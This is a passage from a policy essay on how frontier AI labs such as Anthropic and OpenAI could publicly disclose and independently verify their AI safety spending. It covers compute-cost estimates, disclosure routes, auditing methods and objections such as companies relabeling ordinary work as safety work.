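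That is a share of an undisclosed total, over about a week, but the company's accounts allow a rough conversion into dollars. The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73% of one frontier lab's computing costs in its 2026 accounts were for something other than serving paying customers. The lab is presumably Anthropic, whose prospectus Gan quotes. If that 73% was all research and development, the July week was typical and every hour of computing cost the same, safety work would have used about $430 million of the $9.86 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter.

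The true amount could easily be much lower, because computing that doesn't serve customers also includes internal uses other than research. The estimate also leaves out salaries. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's safety computing costs hundreds of millions of dollars a quarter. Anthropic could replace this guess with an actual figure by publishing the total used to calculate the 6%.

Anthropic described computing power as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). The company also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it and monitor figures such as computing power. Unlike an accountant, they may be able to judge whether a project labelled as safety research really is safety research.

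### Five ways to get a figure into a public document

| Route | Who could require it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A programme line or a Schedule O note in Form 990 | The IRS, if it changed the form; otherwise the charity decides | The IRS; the charity's auditor, if the audited accounts show the same programme |
| A spending measure in a benefit statement | The company's board | Nobody has to; the board could hire an accountant |
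| A charter clause on publication and an outside standard | Stockholders, voting on a proposal from the board | Whoever the clause names |
| A condition agreed with an attorney general | The attorney general, with OpenAI's consent | The attorney general's staff, or accountants they hire |
| A voluntary figure with an accountant's assurance | The company's management | The accountant |

The OpenAI Foundation could easily list AI safety in Part III of its Form 990 as a programme separate from health and jobs. It would need only its grant agreements and payment records, and readers could compare the total with the list of recipients at the back of the return.

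The Group's spending isn't part of the Foundation's expenses, though the Foundation could state it in Schedule O. The signing officer would then be vouching for the figure, but no other number in the return would have to match it, so a mistake could go unnoticed. Anthropic doesn't file a Form 990, so it can't report a figure this way.

**Benefit statements.** Anthropic's board could use the wide leeway experts described to Ortutay to adopt a demanding measure such as safety spending. To calculate this, the company would need payroll records sorted by team, logs of chip use and an internal price for an hour of computing. The obvious place to publish the figure is Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, which has an appendix that could hold the definitions. But a board can drop the measure after a bad year.

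A charter clause could prevent that by requiring the company to publish the figure every year and follow an outside standard. At Anthropic, the founders control so many votes that their support would probably decide whether the clause is adopted. The larger obstacle is that no recognised body has written a standard for AI safety spending. Westover and Sheffield's draft is a possible start, since they want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. The clause should name the standard without copying its text, because definitions in this field go out of date quickly and charters are slow to change.

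Disclosure through an attorney general is possible only for OpenAI, which already has to publish a yearly report under its agreement with California. The state could ask for safety staff numbers, computing power and spending in that report, but it would need OpenAI's consent to require them. Its best chance to get that consent would be when OpenAI wants something in return, such as approval for a change to the nonprofit's control. State officials could demand the supporting records and hire accountants to review them. OpenAI could fairly complain that such an agreement would not bind its competitors.

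A voluntary figure with assurance is the fastest option because it needs no vote and no regulator. The company writes its own rules for the figure, calculates it and pays an accounting firm to check it. American accountants offer several levels of service. In an examination, the firm tests the evidence thoroughly and gives an opinion. In a review, it does less work and gives weaker assurance. It can also carry out a list of agreed checks and report the results without giving an opinion. Readers need to know which service the company bought, since the company might call any of them independent verification in a press release.

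Dean and Larsen propose that companies first publish their computing reports in the safety frameworks that California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires of large developers. They want companies to move the reports as soon as possible into documents that carry real legal liability, such as financial disclosures. For Anthropic, that could mean its annual report to the SEC.

Anthropic's most practical option is probably to combine two of these routes, with its board adopting the measure and an accountant examining the figure before it goes into the Public Benefit Report. For OpenAI, the yearly report it owes California is a better place for the figure, because a public official can already ask questions about that report.

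### What an accountant could and couldn't confirm

Checking the invented developer's $450 million for staff would be routine for an accountant, who would pick a sample of employees, confirm that each belonged to a safety team as the company defined it, compare their reported pay with payroll records, and make sure nobody was counted twice.

The $300 million for computing would take more effort to verify. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", which the company allocates among research, model development, customers and internal use. No machines are reserved for safety, so the accountant would need records of what each job used. Dean and Larsen propose a log that lists each job's owner, chip type, time, code and data. The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100.

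The company would also need a rule for counting idle chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of a company's computing capacity is idle and 4% goes to research that has almost no effect on capabilities. Dividing the idle capacity proportionally among the active uses would raise that 4% to about 4.3%, so in this example the rule for idle chips matters little compared with the rule for dual-purpose training.

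Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says auditors must confirm that the chips they can see were used as the company reported and that the company isn't using other chips out of sight. Lifland wants these reports to be used to enforce limits on AI research, and a hidden data centre would seriously undermine those limits.

Hidden chips would distort a safety figure given as a percentage much more than one given in dollars. A developer that wants to look generous has no reason to hide its safety computing, but it could nearly double safety's apparent share by leaving half its capabilities research out of the total. For a listed company, an accountant could partly check for this by comparing the total in the computing logs with the computing bill in the audited accounts.

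Verifying the figure would not establish that the spending reduced any risk. An accountant could confirm that 40 people studied deception in AI models all year and used the chips the company reported, but other researchers would have to judge whether they learned anything that would help control a model. The accountant could also check that the definition of safety spending was clear enough to apply and visible to readers, but couldn't vouch for it beyond that.

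### The objections

The most serious objection is that a published figure would encourage companies to relabel ordinary work as safety. Charities' treatment of fundraising costs is a good reason to expect this, and pressure to reach a target would make the relabeling worse. Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If the invented developer had a budget of $5 billion and faced a similar target, it could meet the target by counting half its dual-purpose training as safety spending.

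Dean and Larsen admit that companies could stretch the categories without lying outright. One remedy they propose is for a company to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research. A project's chance of selection would depend on how much computing it used. If mislabelled projects made up 20% of that computing, the chance that all 30 picks would miss them is about 0.1%. If they made up 5%, the chance is about 21%. Even when a mislabelled project was picked, readers would still have to recognise the mislabelling from a description the company wrote.

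Companies might also object that the figure would reveal their strategy to competitors. This objection is weak for yearly totals, because Anthropic has already published its computing costs to the nearest million dollars and the share of research computing that goes to safety, and a rival would learn little more from four annual amounts. The objection is stronger for descriptions of individual projects, especially in security, where details could help an attacker. A company could reasonably show those details only to the people checking the figure.

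A spending figure also measures effort rather than results. A developer that hired 200 mediocre researchers could look twice as responsible as one that hired 100 excellent ones. This seems to me a strong reason not to rank companies by spending.

One argument against keeping safety budgets secret is that outsiders who can see a company's results but not its resources can't tell whether it is neglecting a problem or finding it difficult. Publishing the budget every year beside results from the same safety tests would help them tell the difference.

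The figure could also make developers look worse for using cheaper methods that work. If a developer replaced $100 million of safety training with an equally good $10 million method, its reported spending would fall by $90 million, and a careless journalist would call that a cut. Disclosing staff and chip hours as well as dollars would help readers see what had changed, though chip hours would also fall if the new method used fewer of them. The developer would have to explain the drop, as listed companies routinely do when their costs change.

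Staff numbers alone would be a poor substitute for spending figures, because AI systems are taking over some of the research. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development computing in the same July week. A safety team that handed half its experiments to AI agents might need fewer people and many more chips, and a headcount would then make it look as if the company had lost interest in safety.
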